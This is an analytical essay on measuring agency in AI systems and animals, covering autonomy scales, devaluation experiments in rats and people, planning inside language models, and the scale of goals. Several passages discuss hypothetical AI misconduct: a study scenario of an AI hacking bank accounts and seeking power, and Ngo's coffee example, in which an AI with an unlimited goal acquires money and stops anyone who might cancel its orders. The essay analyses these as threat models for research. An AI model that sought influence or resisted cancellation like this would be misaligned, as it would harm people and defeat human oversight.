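On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, a system with an intermediate impact on its environment scores 2 if the environment is simulated and 4, the same as Waymo, if it is physical. Driving software with that level of impact would therefore go up two levels when a company moves it from a simulator to a car, even though the software is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the profile of one underlying model may "vary hugely" with its environment and tools, and they ask at what point it becomes a different agent.

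(Their scale has no obvious place for an AI that trades shares by itself, which acts neither through people nor on tangible objects. This is odd, because they use just such an AI to explain why efficacy matters.)

Instructions can change as easily. A user could give a model ten papers and a template for summarising them, or give the same model only a topic, which leaves it far more to decide. The literature-review example from Chan and colleagues doesn't isolate this effect, because replacing a search engine with an automated reviewer changes the system and its internet access as well as the request.

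People's judgements about AI seem to depend heavily on the instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts, and varied what they called its agency. In the low-agency story, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the medium-agency story, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In the high-agency story, the AI begins to seek power and chooses both the goal and the method. Participants rated how far each party caused the outcome, from 0 to 100:

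| AI's agency | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 |
| High | 78 | 48 |

Changing the user's request is enough to turn the low-agency story into the medium-agency one, and this change reversed the ranking. The high-agency story changes the system much more, by giving the AI its own aim of gaining power, yet the causal ratings for medium and high agency did not differ significantly. The reversal may have occurred partly because only the user in the low-agency story asks for a crime. The experiment also measures what people think of AI systems, which may be a poor guide to the systems themselves.

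The line between system and deployment is sometimes unclear because "the system" can mean either a model or the product around it. Shavit and colleagues note that developers raise models' scores by adding browsing, code execution and "chain-of-thought", in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that memory lets an agent carry out sequences of actions that persist over time. A model with a notebook may therefore plan further ahead than the same model without one. In that case, planning is a trait of the model and notebook together, and anyone who reports a score has to say whether it belongs to the model alone or to the combination.

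Even so, the distinction matters for testing whether one trait can occur without another. A model that plans well but has no direct impact on the world separates those two traits only trivially, because anyone can produce such a model by revoking its permissions. The four characteristics on Chan and colleagues' list form six pairs. If underspecification describes the request, only one pair, goal-directedness and long-term planning, could separate in a way that provides evidence about how the system itself works.

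### Two attempts at measurement

The Autonomous Agency Scale gives a system two scores from 0 to 5 on each dimension, an "active" score for when it is working for a user and an "ambient" score for when it is idle. To earn an ambient score of 4, the system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state.

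Claude Code, a coding agent, averaged 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and users had scheduled everything it did while idle. ChatGPT averaged 1.57 when active and 0.86 when idle. Presgraves explains this by distinguishing the product from the model, since a very capable model can be part of a product that mostly waits for messages. Airi, a companion program, averaged 3.71 when active and 3.86 when idle, and was the only one of the six systems to score a 4 while idle.

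These scores have had little validation. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. He scored Airi after about eleven months of interaction, but relied on documentation and product behaviour for the other five systems. Airi's idle scores also depend on treating its internal timer as machinery that supplies computing time rather than as a schedule. A rater who disagreed would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's idle 4s, its average would drop from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above the 1.86 of the next system, Hermes. Presgraves discloses these problems, saying that nobody knows how far independent raters would agree and that he developed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to score.

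Wilson and colleagues calculate agency instead of rating it. They use active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. They measure its agency by "empowerment", the maximum of I(A; O) over all the ways it could choose its actions. I(A; O) is the information, in bits, that the agent's next action A and the observation O that follows carry about each other. If the agent has n possible actions and no two can lead to the same observation, its empowerment is log₂ n.

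The test is a simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Left and right are both traps that the agent can't leave, so it will keep observing whatever it finds there. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option and the cue as a second. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In a trap, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

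Wilson and colleagues describe these values as intermediate, low and high agency. But all three belong to the same agent at different points in the maze, and the trap would reduce any agent's value to 0, however it thinks. Intentionality, rationality and explainability are traits of the system, but the number meant to track them depends heavily on circumstances and doesn't score the three separately.

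Empowerment also depends on how the calculation is set up. In a standard software version of the maze, which divides observations more finely, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. If the calculation accounts for what the agent wants, an agent that loves cheese always scores 0, because there is only one thing it will do. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge both complications.

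### What would make one list better than another

How useful a list is depends on its purpose. Mixing the three kinds of item suits Shavit and colleagues, because a developer, a deploying company and a user can each change something different. A regulator worried about accidents also needs to know about permissions, since a mediocre planner in charge of a power station may be more dangerous than an excellent one in a simulator. But a score that rises whenever a user writes a shorter prompt would mislead someone who wants to know whether a system has goals of its own.

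A list of the components of agency should also avoid traits that measure competence instead. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to do this by describing agency independently of intelligence. It proposes three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification) and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails). It chooses these three because they appear most often in the literature, which is weak support, but the aim is sensible. Generality and goal complexity, by contrast, rise almost automatically as a system becomes more capable, so a high score on them could mean that a system is more of an agent or just that it is more competent.

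Each item should also add information that the others don't. Bent sees a good deal of overlap between "independent execution" and "directness of impact", for example. The definitions differ, since a system could work reliably by itself on a report that a person then has to approve. Finding out whether the two scores differ often enough to justify separate entries would take scores for many systems from raters who agree with each other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles cover only four systems and support each level with a short description instead of a test of agreement between raters.

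A stronger test would be how well a list's profiles predict behaviour. For instance, a regulator might want to know which systems will keep pursuing a task after the user cancels it. If a system's profile on one list predicted this better than its general ability did, at least that regulator would have a reason to prefer that list to its rivals.

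## Planning and consequentialism

Planning and consequentialism are perhaps the hardest of Ngo's traits to separate, because people usually plan in order to get something they want. But consequentialism requires ranking plans by the value of their outcomes, and a system can plan without doing that. A system can also choose by outcomes without planning far ahead.

A program could arrange royal funerals by comparing thousands of possible processions, each with hundreds of steps, and picking the one with the fewest breaches of protocol, such as a duke walking ahead of a queen. It would have to predict some effects, since the coffin can't leave the chapel before it arrives there, but it wouldn't rank plans by their effects. It would recommend the procession with the fewest breaches even if a storm was forecast and the mourners would be in the rain for three hours.

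To test whether a planner is consequentialist, we can keep the steps of a plan the same, change what they lead to, and see whether the plan's ranking changes. The funeral program's ranking doesn't change. This test is more useful than counting "no breach of protocol" as an outcome that the program ranks highly, because then every way of choosing would be consequentialist, and the word would be as empty as the utility function that a stone maximises.

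An animal that considers only its next move barely plans, but what it does can still depend entirely on what it expects to get. Suppose a path forks, with three berries to the left, one to the right, and a bush with twenty further along on the right. The animal goes left, because three is more than one. If it learns that the berries on the left are poisonous, it goes right straight away.

Both examples are imaginary. For real animals, psychologists have a good test of consequentialism, although they don't call it that.

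### Predicting outcomes or repeating what worked

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews decades of research on two ways of choosing. In model-based choice, an animal uses an internal model of its surroundings to predict what each action would lead to, then picks the action whose outcome it currently wants most. In habitual or "model-free" choice, it repeats actions that led to rewards in the past. Psychologists call model-based choice "goal-directed", but they mean less by this than Ngo does. Their term requires only that the animal knows what its action leads to and wants that outcome at the time.

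Suppose that a rat presses a lever for food worth 1. If it is a habitual learner, it keeps a stored value V for pressing, which starts at 0. After each press, V moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r that the rat received:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

After 50 rewarded presses, V is about 0.99. Then the food becomes poisonous, and its worth drops from 1 to −1, as in a simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. A model-based rat predicts that pressing will produce food worth −1 and prefers to do nothing, which is worth 0. The habitual rat presses, because V is still 0.99 and only the result of another press can change it. If the rat ate the poisoned food after every press, V would fall below 0 on the seventh. If the lever delivered nothing, V would shrink towards 0 without crossing it and still be 0.48 after seven presses.

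Efficient behaviour over many steps is weak evidence of planning, because habits can produce it too. In many model-free methods, the agent updates its value estimate at each step using its estimate at the next, so the value of a reward at the end gradually spreads back to the beginning. A rat could run a long maze by taking the turn with the highest stored value at each junction, without considering a sequence of turns.

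Planning further ahead also takes much more computation. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps and about a million sequences of twenty. Dolan and Dayan point out that the demands on working memory soon become unrealistic, which helps explain why an animal that can plan would also have habits.

### The devaluation test

The test for telling the two apart is called outcome devaluation. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, credit the standard version to the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. Dickinson later developed this line of work with Bernard Balleine. It goes as follows:

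1. The researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat as many as it wants or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count how often it presses. They compare this with pressing for a food that has kept its value.

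Pressing the lever never gives the rat a pellet it doesn't want, so the rat can't have learned from experience that pressing now has a bad result. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with how it now feels about the food. Rats do press less after moderate training, but Adams, Dickinson and others found that after extensive training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

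A related test changes the effect of pressing instead of the value of the food. The researchers make the food equally available whether or not the rat presses, and a rat that chooses its actions by their outcomes then presses less.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by making an outcome more valuable. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either water or a salt solution. The researchers later deprived them of salt, and the rats trained with the salt solution pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had evidently learned that the solution was salty when this was still of no use to them.

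Failing the test is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give the example of rats that learn to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty instead. Their pressing changes only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the rats weren't choosing by outcomes, when they just hadn't learned what the solution was worth to them when thirsty.

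A similar problem arises when the devaluation is too weak. An animal that still somewhat likes the food has a good reason to press. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this has led researchers to misclassify goal-directed actions as habits.

Overtraining produces habits less reliably than the early experiments suggested. It works best when there is a single action with a single outcome, on an "interval" schedule, where a press earns food only after some time has passed. On a "ratio" schedule, food depends on the number of presses. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that the food's value appeared to influence pressing more as training went on. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked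 for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions still pressed less when the researchers let them drink some beforehand. Giving rats a choice of actions also seems to prevent habits.

Smooth performance also doesn't show that a behaviour is a habit. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, rats practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. Both groups were equally sensitive to devaluation on an overall measure.

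So a rat's level of consequentialism can vary. The same animal may choose by outcomes in one task and by habit in another, or change from one to the other over a few weeks of practice.

### What brain damage removes

Surgery on rats can remove either kind of choice. In the best-known study, *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex. The table shows whether the rats' pressing then depended on the food's current value.

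| Rats | After limited training | After extended training |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | yes | no |
| Prelimbic damage | no | no |
| Infralimbic damage | yes | yes |

Damage to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, has similar effects, which depend on the part damaged. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial part form habits early, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral part remain sensitive to the food's value even after long training. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes this as a possible double dissociation.

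The caution is justified, because the devaluation test gives only one score. The two kinds of damage change that score in opposite directions, which could happen if a single mechanism set the balance between outcomes and habits. Better evidence for separate systems is that rats with prelimbic damage keep pressing the lever, so something other than the food's current value must be driving them.

The infralimbic results are also hard to explain as the simple removal of a habit. *Investigating habits* reports that overtrained rats with the damage pressed more than normal for the food that had kept its value, and that their pressing for the devalued food didn't rise. This restored the gap between the two foods, but if the damage had simply removed a habit, one would expect the rats to press less for the devalued food.

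None of this separates planning from consequentialism, because model-based choice combines predicting outcomes with evaluating them, and a rat that loses it might have lost either ability. A study of monkeys, *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, comes closer to separating them. Monkeys with damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did badly on a task that required carrying out a strategy, but they responded normally to devaluation. Monkeys with damage to the orbital prefrontal cortex were impaired on devaluation. This suggests that following a strategy and responding to the value of an outcome depend on partly different areas. However, the differences in devaluation were only just statistically significant, and carrying out a strategy isn't the same as considering several plans.

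### People who know what they want

Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, gave a version of the test to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Participants learned that one key made a vending machine deliver capsules of sweet food and another key delivered savoury food, then pressed for as much of each as they wanted. The researchers gave them a bowlful of one of the foods and told them to eat as much as they could. Participants could then use the machines again, but would have to eat whatever they obtained.

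After filling up on one food, healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage chose it less often. The six other patients chose it as often as before. They had learned normally which key did what, and they said they wanted the food less. So they seem to have had the relevant knowledge and preference, but didn't use the preference to choose.

Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, point out that the machines kept delivering capsules during the final stage, which is a weakness because a healthy person could have learned to avoid a key by seeing unwanted food come out. The patients might have trouble changing any established behaviour, which would fit earlier findings that people with such damage are slow to adjust when a choice is no longer rewarded. Manohar and Akam suggest repeating the experiment without delivering food until the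 end, and comparing it with a version in which one key stops working.

*Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* reports a similar gap between wanting and choosing in people with persistent psychosis. Some remembered which action produced which food and rated the devalued food lower, yet didn't change their choices accordingly. Their ratings fell less than other people's, but this smaller drop didn't explain the impairment.

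A system can represent outcomes, and even evaluate them correctly, without choosing by them. It counts as consequentialist only if its evaluations affect what it does. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, looked for this connection in 59 healthy people. They found that how strongly part of the left prefrontal cortex represented an outcome in advance predicted how sensitive a person was to devaluation, but they describe the finding as preliminary.

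Brain damage can make people less sensitive to outcomes, and long practice does the same in some rats. The evidence that practice has this effect in people is mixed. Tricomi and colleagues found that people who spent three days pressing keys for snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had spent one. De Wit and colleagues later failed to produce the effect in five experiments, two of which were close replications.

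In one replication, the one-day group pressed an average of 2,105 times during training and the three-day group 11,407 times. The researchers then let each person eat as much as they wanted of either M&Ms or popcorn. Both groups reduced their pressing for that snack more than their pressing for the other, and there was moderate evidence against any difference between the groups. The three-day group was more likely to report pressing without having to consciously remember to, so the action apparently came to feel more automatic without becoming a habit in the relevant sense.

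In another of the experiments, participants learned to avoid an electric shock to either wrist by pressing a pedal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People who had done 99 training trials were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than people who had done six.

These results don't show that people are immune to habits. Participants still made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and even longer training might have had an effect. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have stressed them and so favoured habits. But healthy people are clearly difficult to train out of choosing by outcomes, at least in simple tasks where they have time to think.

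### Belief, desire and long plans

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these experiments into a test of whether an animal acts intentionally. As Bernhard Hommel describes the test in *GOALIATH*, an animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Heyes and Dickinson also require the belief and the desire to interact rationally in producing the action, and Reber's patients seem to fail this requirement.

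Many animals that behave sensibly in nature fail this test. One of Heyes and Dickinson's examples is a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, but once the food returned, it started again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had understood that pecking prevented the food, getting food by not pecking should have encouraged it to hold back.

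Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always revise some other assumption. For instance, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl when they would have done better to walk away still got food about 30% of the time, which may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson accepted the general point and said they had never claimed their tests were decisive. But they thought the pigeon's cycles counted against this particular explanation, since success at holding back restored the pecking. They also worried that people would never give up explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires unless someone said what would count against such explanations.

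Even if the criteria are sound, an animal can meet them without planning far ahead. To pass the devaluation test, a rat needs only to know that pressing the lever produces pellets and to no longer want them. The imaginary animal at the fork would pass. The funeral program would fail because making its results worse wouldn't change its choice, even though it plans much further ahead than any rat in a lever box. So the test measures consequentialism but hardly measures planning.

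Testing for planning requires a task with more than one step. Dolan and Dayan describe one by Daw and colleagues, in which a first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another. Suppose option A usually leads to stage X, but this time it leads to Y, and the person wins a reward there. A habitual chooser picks A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based chooser is more likely to pick B, because B usually leads to Y. Most people's choices fitted a mixture of the two, in proportions that varied widely. When people had to do another demanding task at the same time, their choices became mostly habitual.

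Two-step tasks test only short plans. Wunderlich and colleagues used a three-step decision tree and found that while people were making their first choice, activity in part of the striatum tracked the values of options deeper in the tree, as expected if they were searching ahead. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus normally fire when the rat is at a particular place. When the rat pauses at a junction, these cells can fire in sequence for places along the possible routes ahead, and the sequences correlate with the route it then chooses. This is fairly direct evidence that rats look ahead, if only as far as the next stretch of maze. Studies of apes and corvids test planning over longer delays. Some neurological patients have trouble specifically with planning.

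### Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can still plan further ahead. Many current systems write out a plan in words before they act, though this doesn't show whether a model also plans internally, in the computation that produces each token.

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyming couplets. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyming word for the end of a line before writing the line. When they altered that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words before it to fit. This is much stronger evidence than showing that the rhyme was predictable, because changing the apparent plan changed the model's behaviour.

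*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that most other work on planning looks for signs of a goal rather than for reasoning directed at it. It proposes that a model plans only if an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word more than one token later, and if the model also works backwards from the word to create a context in which it fits. A model reading "The capital of Texas is" may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from answering "Austin". This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model hasn't shaped any of the sentence to lead up to "Austin".

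*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. Researchers can detect information by "probing", which means training a simple program to read it from the model's internal activity. To show that the model uses it, they have to intervene, for example by copying activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

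Planning of this kind isn't universal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B completed the same rhyming task by improvising, with no explicit internal sign of the rhyme in advance. This is the behavioural problem again, since two models can both write good couplets when only one plans. The paper does find planning in other cases, including in a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. That training seems to refine planning rather than create it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* links planning to model size, which fits the contrast between Gemma and Claude, although the two models differ in many other ways.

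How far ahead models plan seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text, and found that models preserve some information about correct continuations that they don't use. This is relevant to Ngo's definition, which requires considering a range of plans, but a model could retain traces of several continuations without comparing them. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), the signs of planning weakened drastically further ahead. They became much stronger as context accumulated, but this evidence is correlational, and later tokens may simply become easier to predict once a pattern is established.

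None of these experiments shows that a model chooses by outcomes. A model that selects "rabbit" and builds a line towards it may do so because couplets in its training text tend to end in rhyming words. Like the funeral program, it organises many steps around a standard of correctness.

A devaluation test would be more informative. Researchers could wait until a model represents "rabbit" as the ending of its next line, then supply information implying that a poem about rabbits would upset the reader, and see whether both the representation and the line change. Forbidding the word wouldn't work, because the model might just be following a rule. Even the indirect test would be hard to interpret if the training text contained many examples of writers tactfully avoiding a subject, since the model could have learned to do this out of habit.

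## Scale: how far an agent's concerns reach

In the devaluation test, the outcome is usually only seconds away. Ngo's trait of scale concerns effects that are much further off in space or time. People often say that a system with this trait is "long-term" or has "large-scale goals", which can mean any of four things:

- Planning depth: how many steps ahead the system works out what would happen.
- Patience: how much a later outcome counts compared with the same outcome now.
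- Breadth: how wide an area, or how many beings, the system's goal covers.
- Limits: whether the system stops trying at some point, either because it has done enough or because going on would take it far outside the situations its goal is about.

Planning depth is part of planning rather than scale. It is easy to find people who have some of the other traits without the rest. A relief worker may care about thousands of strangers but aim only to get them through the week, while a parent may save for decades for one child. One stamp collector may want only to complete a particular series, while another may never have enough stamps.

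### Seeing the future and caring about it

The usual way to represent patience is a discounted sum of values:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the value the system gets now, r₁ the value it gets one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a value by γ.

Suppose a planner can have 10 units now, or 2 units at each of the next 20 steps. The second option pays 40 units in total, but none immediately. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, those 40 units are worth only about 2 now, so the planner takes the 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth about 24.4, so it takes the second option. The planner has the same information and looks equally far ahead in both cases. Its choice switches from the first option to the second when γ rises above about 0.84.

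A patient planner can also take the 10 units because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If its discount factor is 0.95 but it considers only five steps, it values the payments at about 8.6 and turns them down. If it considers a sixth step, the total rises to about 10.1 and it invests. So watching a system take the 10 units doesn't show whether it is impatient or short-sighted. Telling it about the later payments could help distinguish the two, because this should change a short-sighted planner's choice but not that of an impatient one, which had already taken those payments into account.

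An agent can even be patient without planning. A habitual learner's stored values can include discounted later rewards, so it can learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later without predicting anything.

A discount factor also means little without the length of a time step. At 0.95 per year, an outcome 20 years away keeps 36% of its value, while at 0.95 per day, an outcome one year away keeps less than a hundred-millionth of its value.

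The formula doesn't determine breadth either, because it adds up whatever the system values. Two factory managers with the same discount factor might both plan 20 years ahead, with one counting only the factory's profits and the other also counting the health of everyone downstream.

### Goals held within a context

Ngo's definition of scale mentions only distance and time, but the comments on *AGI safety from first principles* show that he was also thinking about limits. A reader asked whether he disagreed that even systems with "very modest and specific goals" have a reason to seek influence, because it would help them do their tasks better.

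Suppose an AI wants one cup of coffee, and each order has an independent 1% chance of going astray. The chance of ending up with no coffee is 1 in 100 with one order, 1 in 10,000 with two, and 1 in a million with three. The gains quickly become tiny but never reach zero, so an AI that wants only to make coffee as likely as possible always has some reason to place another order, acquire more money, or stop anyone who might cancel. A goal without limits is enough to create these incentives, even if the AI is impatient and cares about nothing beyond one cup, although a ten-minute deadline would leave it little time to seize power.

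Ngo also used coffee as an example, giving two reasons why someone might not order ten coffees to be slightly surer of getting one. They might want to save money. Or they might think of their goal as just getting a coffee, rather than making coffee as likely as possible, and the goal isn't important enough for them to extend it beyond the usual circumstances.

His example of the person who would give up on putting a cup on a table if it required world peace works the same way. The person has in mind a particular cup and table, and a rough idea of the kinds of action involved. Ngo says the person gives up because concepts depend on context and people can tell when the context has changed drastically, not because the person has safe values. He came to think of large-scale goals as goals with a mental "ignore context" tag attached. Some people have such goals, and he thought an AI could too.

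The reader wasn't immediately persuaded. Humans launched rockets without being trained to, so an AI might seek influence even if it never had the chance to in training. The reader also wondered whether Ngo was assuming that the AI had common sense and was therefore already aligned with what people want. Ngo answered that common sense might be hard to avoid, because it may be how minds work by default, and because an AI trained to obey instructions would do badly without some grasp of what people mean.

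The two sides make different assumptions about how a system represents a goal. In the argument from modest goals, a goal is a ranking of every possible outcome, however strange. Any outcome with the coffee ranks above the same outcome without it, so an agent that wants nothing else will do whatever it takes to get the coffee, however large the obstacles. Ngo thinks an agent forms its goals out of the concepts it has. If those concepts only apply to ordinary situations, its goals don't rank extraordinary ones, and the agent has no reason to bring them about.

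Everyday human behaviour seems to support Ngo's view, but less strongly than it might appear, because people also want many other things. Someone who gives up on the coffee may just prefer to do something else. A fairer test would make extra orders free, point them out to the person, and see whether they still ordered only one.

Even if Ngo is right about context, it may not restrict an AI much. He thought limited goals were more natural for a task such as managing a specific factory, but factory managers routinely borrow money, buy out suppliers and lobby officials. An AI that learned the job from their example could treat quite a lot of influence-seeking as normal.

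Ngo expects goals to generalise beyond the situations in which an AI learned them. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the corresponding objects in the much larger real world, which would broaden its goals. An agent always rewarded for gathering resources might come to want as many as possible, a goal without limits. He also points out that some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never significantly selected for caring about this. And he expects developers to extend AIs' time horizons deliberately, because a job like running a company requires considering consequences years away.

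*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a later paper that Ngo co-wrote, replaces "large-scale" with "broadly-scoped", which describes goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. The new term is clearer about context because it includes goals that the agent keeps in unprecedented situations. But a goal needs to meet only one of these criteria, so goals can qualify in very different ways.

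The paper also gives a reason to doubt that goals will stay within a context. Training may favour simple goals, and a goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler than one that lists exceptions. Ngo's earlier comments suggest the opposite, that the limited goal comes naturally and a network would have to learn to ignore context. Which goal is simpler depends on whether the network has to learn the restriction separately or learns it as part of the concept, and neither argument settles that.

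### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin has an idea similar to scale, but he applies it to much simpler systems. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he proposes comparing agents by their "cognitive light cones". The edge of an agent's cone is the most distant set of events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. The table gives examples from that paper and from Pezzulo and Levin's *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026).

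| System | Reach of its goals |
|---|---|
| Single cell | its own metabolism, over microns and minutes |
| Bacterium | the sugar concentration around it |
| Group of amphibian cells | building a whole limb, and rebuilding it after an injury |
| Tick | its immediate surroundings, with very little memory or prediction |
| Dog | some distance and time, but probably not the next town or next month |
| Human | world food prices over the coming century, or the fate of the sun |

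Levin also uses the idea to explain cancer. The cells of a healthy body maintain its organs for decades, often much longer than any of those cells lives. A cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours goes back to multiplying and moving to wherever conditions suit it, which may kill both the body and the cell within a year. Levin thinks the self that the cell works for has shrunk from the whole body to the cell alone, and that the cell is no more selfish than before.

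This account predicts that changing the electrical signals between cells should start or prevent cancer, and there is evidence for both. In genetically normal tadpoles, researchers made normal pigment cells behave like metastatic cancer by changing the voltage of certain other cells. The reverse change in voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These striking results are better evidence about electrical communication than about goals, because we would expect the same results if voltage simply switched growth on and off.

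A light cone differs from Ngo's scale in two ways. It counts what a system can pursue, whereas scale depends on what influences the system's choices. Someone who understands the world food market may not care about it at all. Levin also uses "goal" in an engineer's sense, for a state that a feedback system works to maintain. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, count a household thermostat as an agent, but not a piece of granite. A thermostat doesn't consider any plans, so Ngo's definition of scale hardly applies to it. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, requires more than feedback. He connects goal-directed behaviour to delayed gratification, or giving up something in the short term for a later gain, which a simple thermostat never does.

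Light cones also don't put all living things in a single order. Pezzulo and Levin say that the dimensions of a cone "do not necessarily co-vary", and suggest that a honey bee can navigate over a fairly large area while having little temporal depth. If another animal stays in one burrow but prepares for winter, its cone covers less space but more time than the bee's, so neither cone contains the other. Calling one of them larger would require deciding how to weigh distance against time.

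### Do cells have goals?

Many biologists object to the lower half of Levin's ranking. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. It passes if it would maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal environment. A gene moved around the nucleus would generally fail. Many cells would pass, as would most whole organisms and some colonies, such as the beehives that beekeepers regularly move. Tissues and organs mostly fail because they need reconnecting in the right way; a skin graft, for example, dies without a blood supply.

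This is awkward for Levin's limb example, since it suggests that any goal of rebuilding the limb belongs to the whole animal rather than to the tissue that rebuilds it. But the result depends somewhat on which environment is chosen, and Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary.

Bourrat and Barron also mention a problem that may be worse for light cones. A cheetah's goal can legitimately be described as catching prey or as producing offspring. Raising offspring takes much longer than a hunt, so the size of the cheetah's light cone depends on which description one chooses, unless there is some way to find out which outcome governs its behaviour. In their own argument, Bourrat and Barron set this problem aside by considering only survival and reproduction, but all organisms have those goals, so those goals are not much use for ranking organisms.

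James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, has a more general objection. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. *Biological agency*, which he wrote with a colleague, argues against the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that this target is too broad. The criticism does not seem to apply to Levin, who accepts with Resnik that some physical mechanism underlies every case of goal-directed activity.

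Levin and Resnik argue that a goal exists wherever treating a system as goal-directed helps people predict and control it well. In one experiment they cite, a stimulus during the first 24 hours led to a leg regrowing over a year and a half. The researchers didn't have to direct each cell, because the tissue regulated the details of its own growth.

This may be a good reason for biologists to talk about goals, but Bourrat and Barron accept that such talk can be useful even where there is no goal. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood is much quicker than describing every muscle fibre, even though the heart fails their test. The shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers control her.

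A cell with a tiny light cone shows that a system can regulate conditions over some distance without planning or consequentialism. It doesn't show that the cell chooses actions for their distant effects, so it is poor evidence that scale can exist without those two traits.

### Long tasks and distant concerns

The length of the tasks an AI can complete is a poor measure of its scale. This applies to the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which express task length in human working time. Completing a long task mostly requires not making a fatal mistake. If a single error ruins the task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The second system can do tasks ten times as long, even if both systems want the same things.

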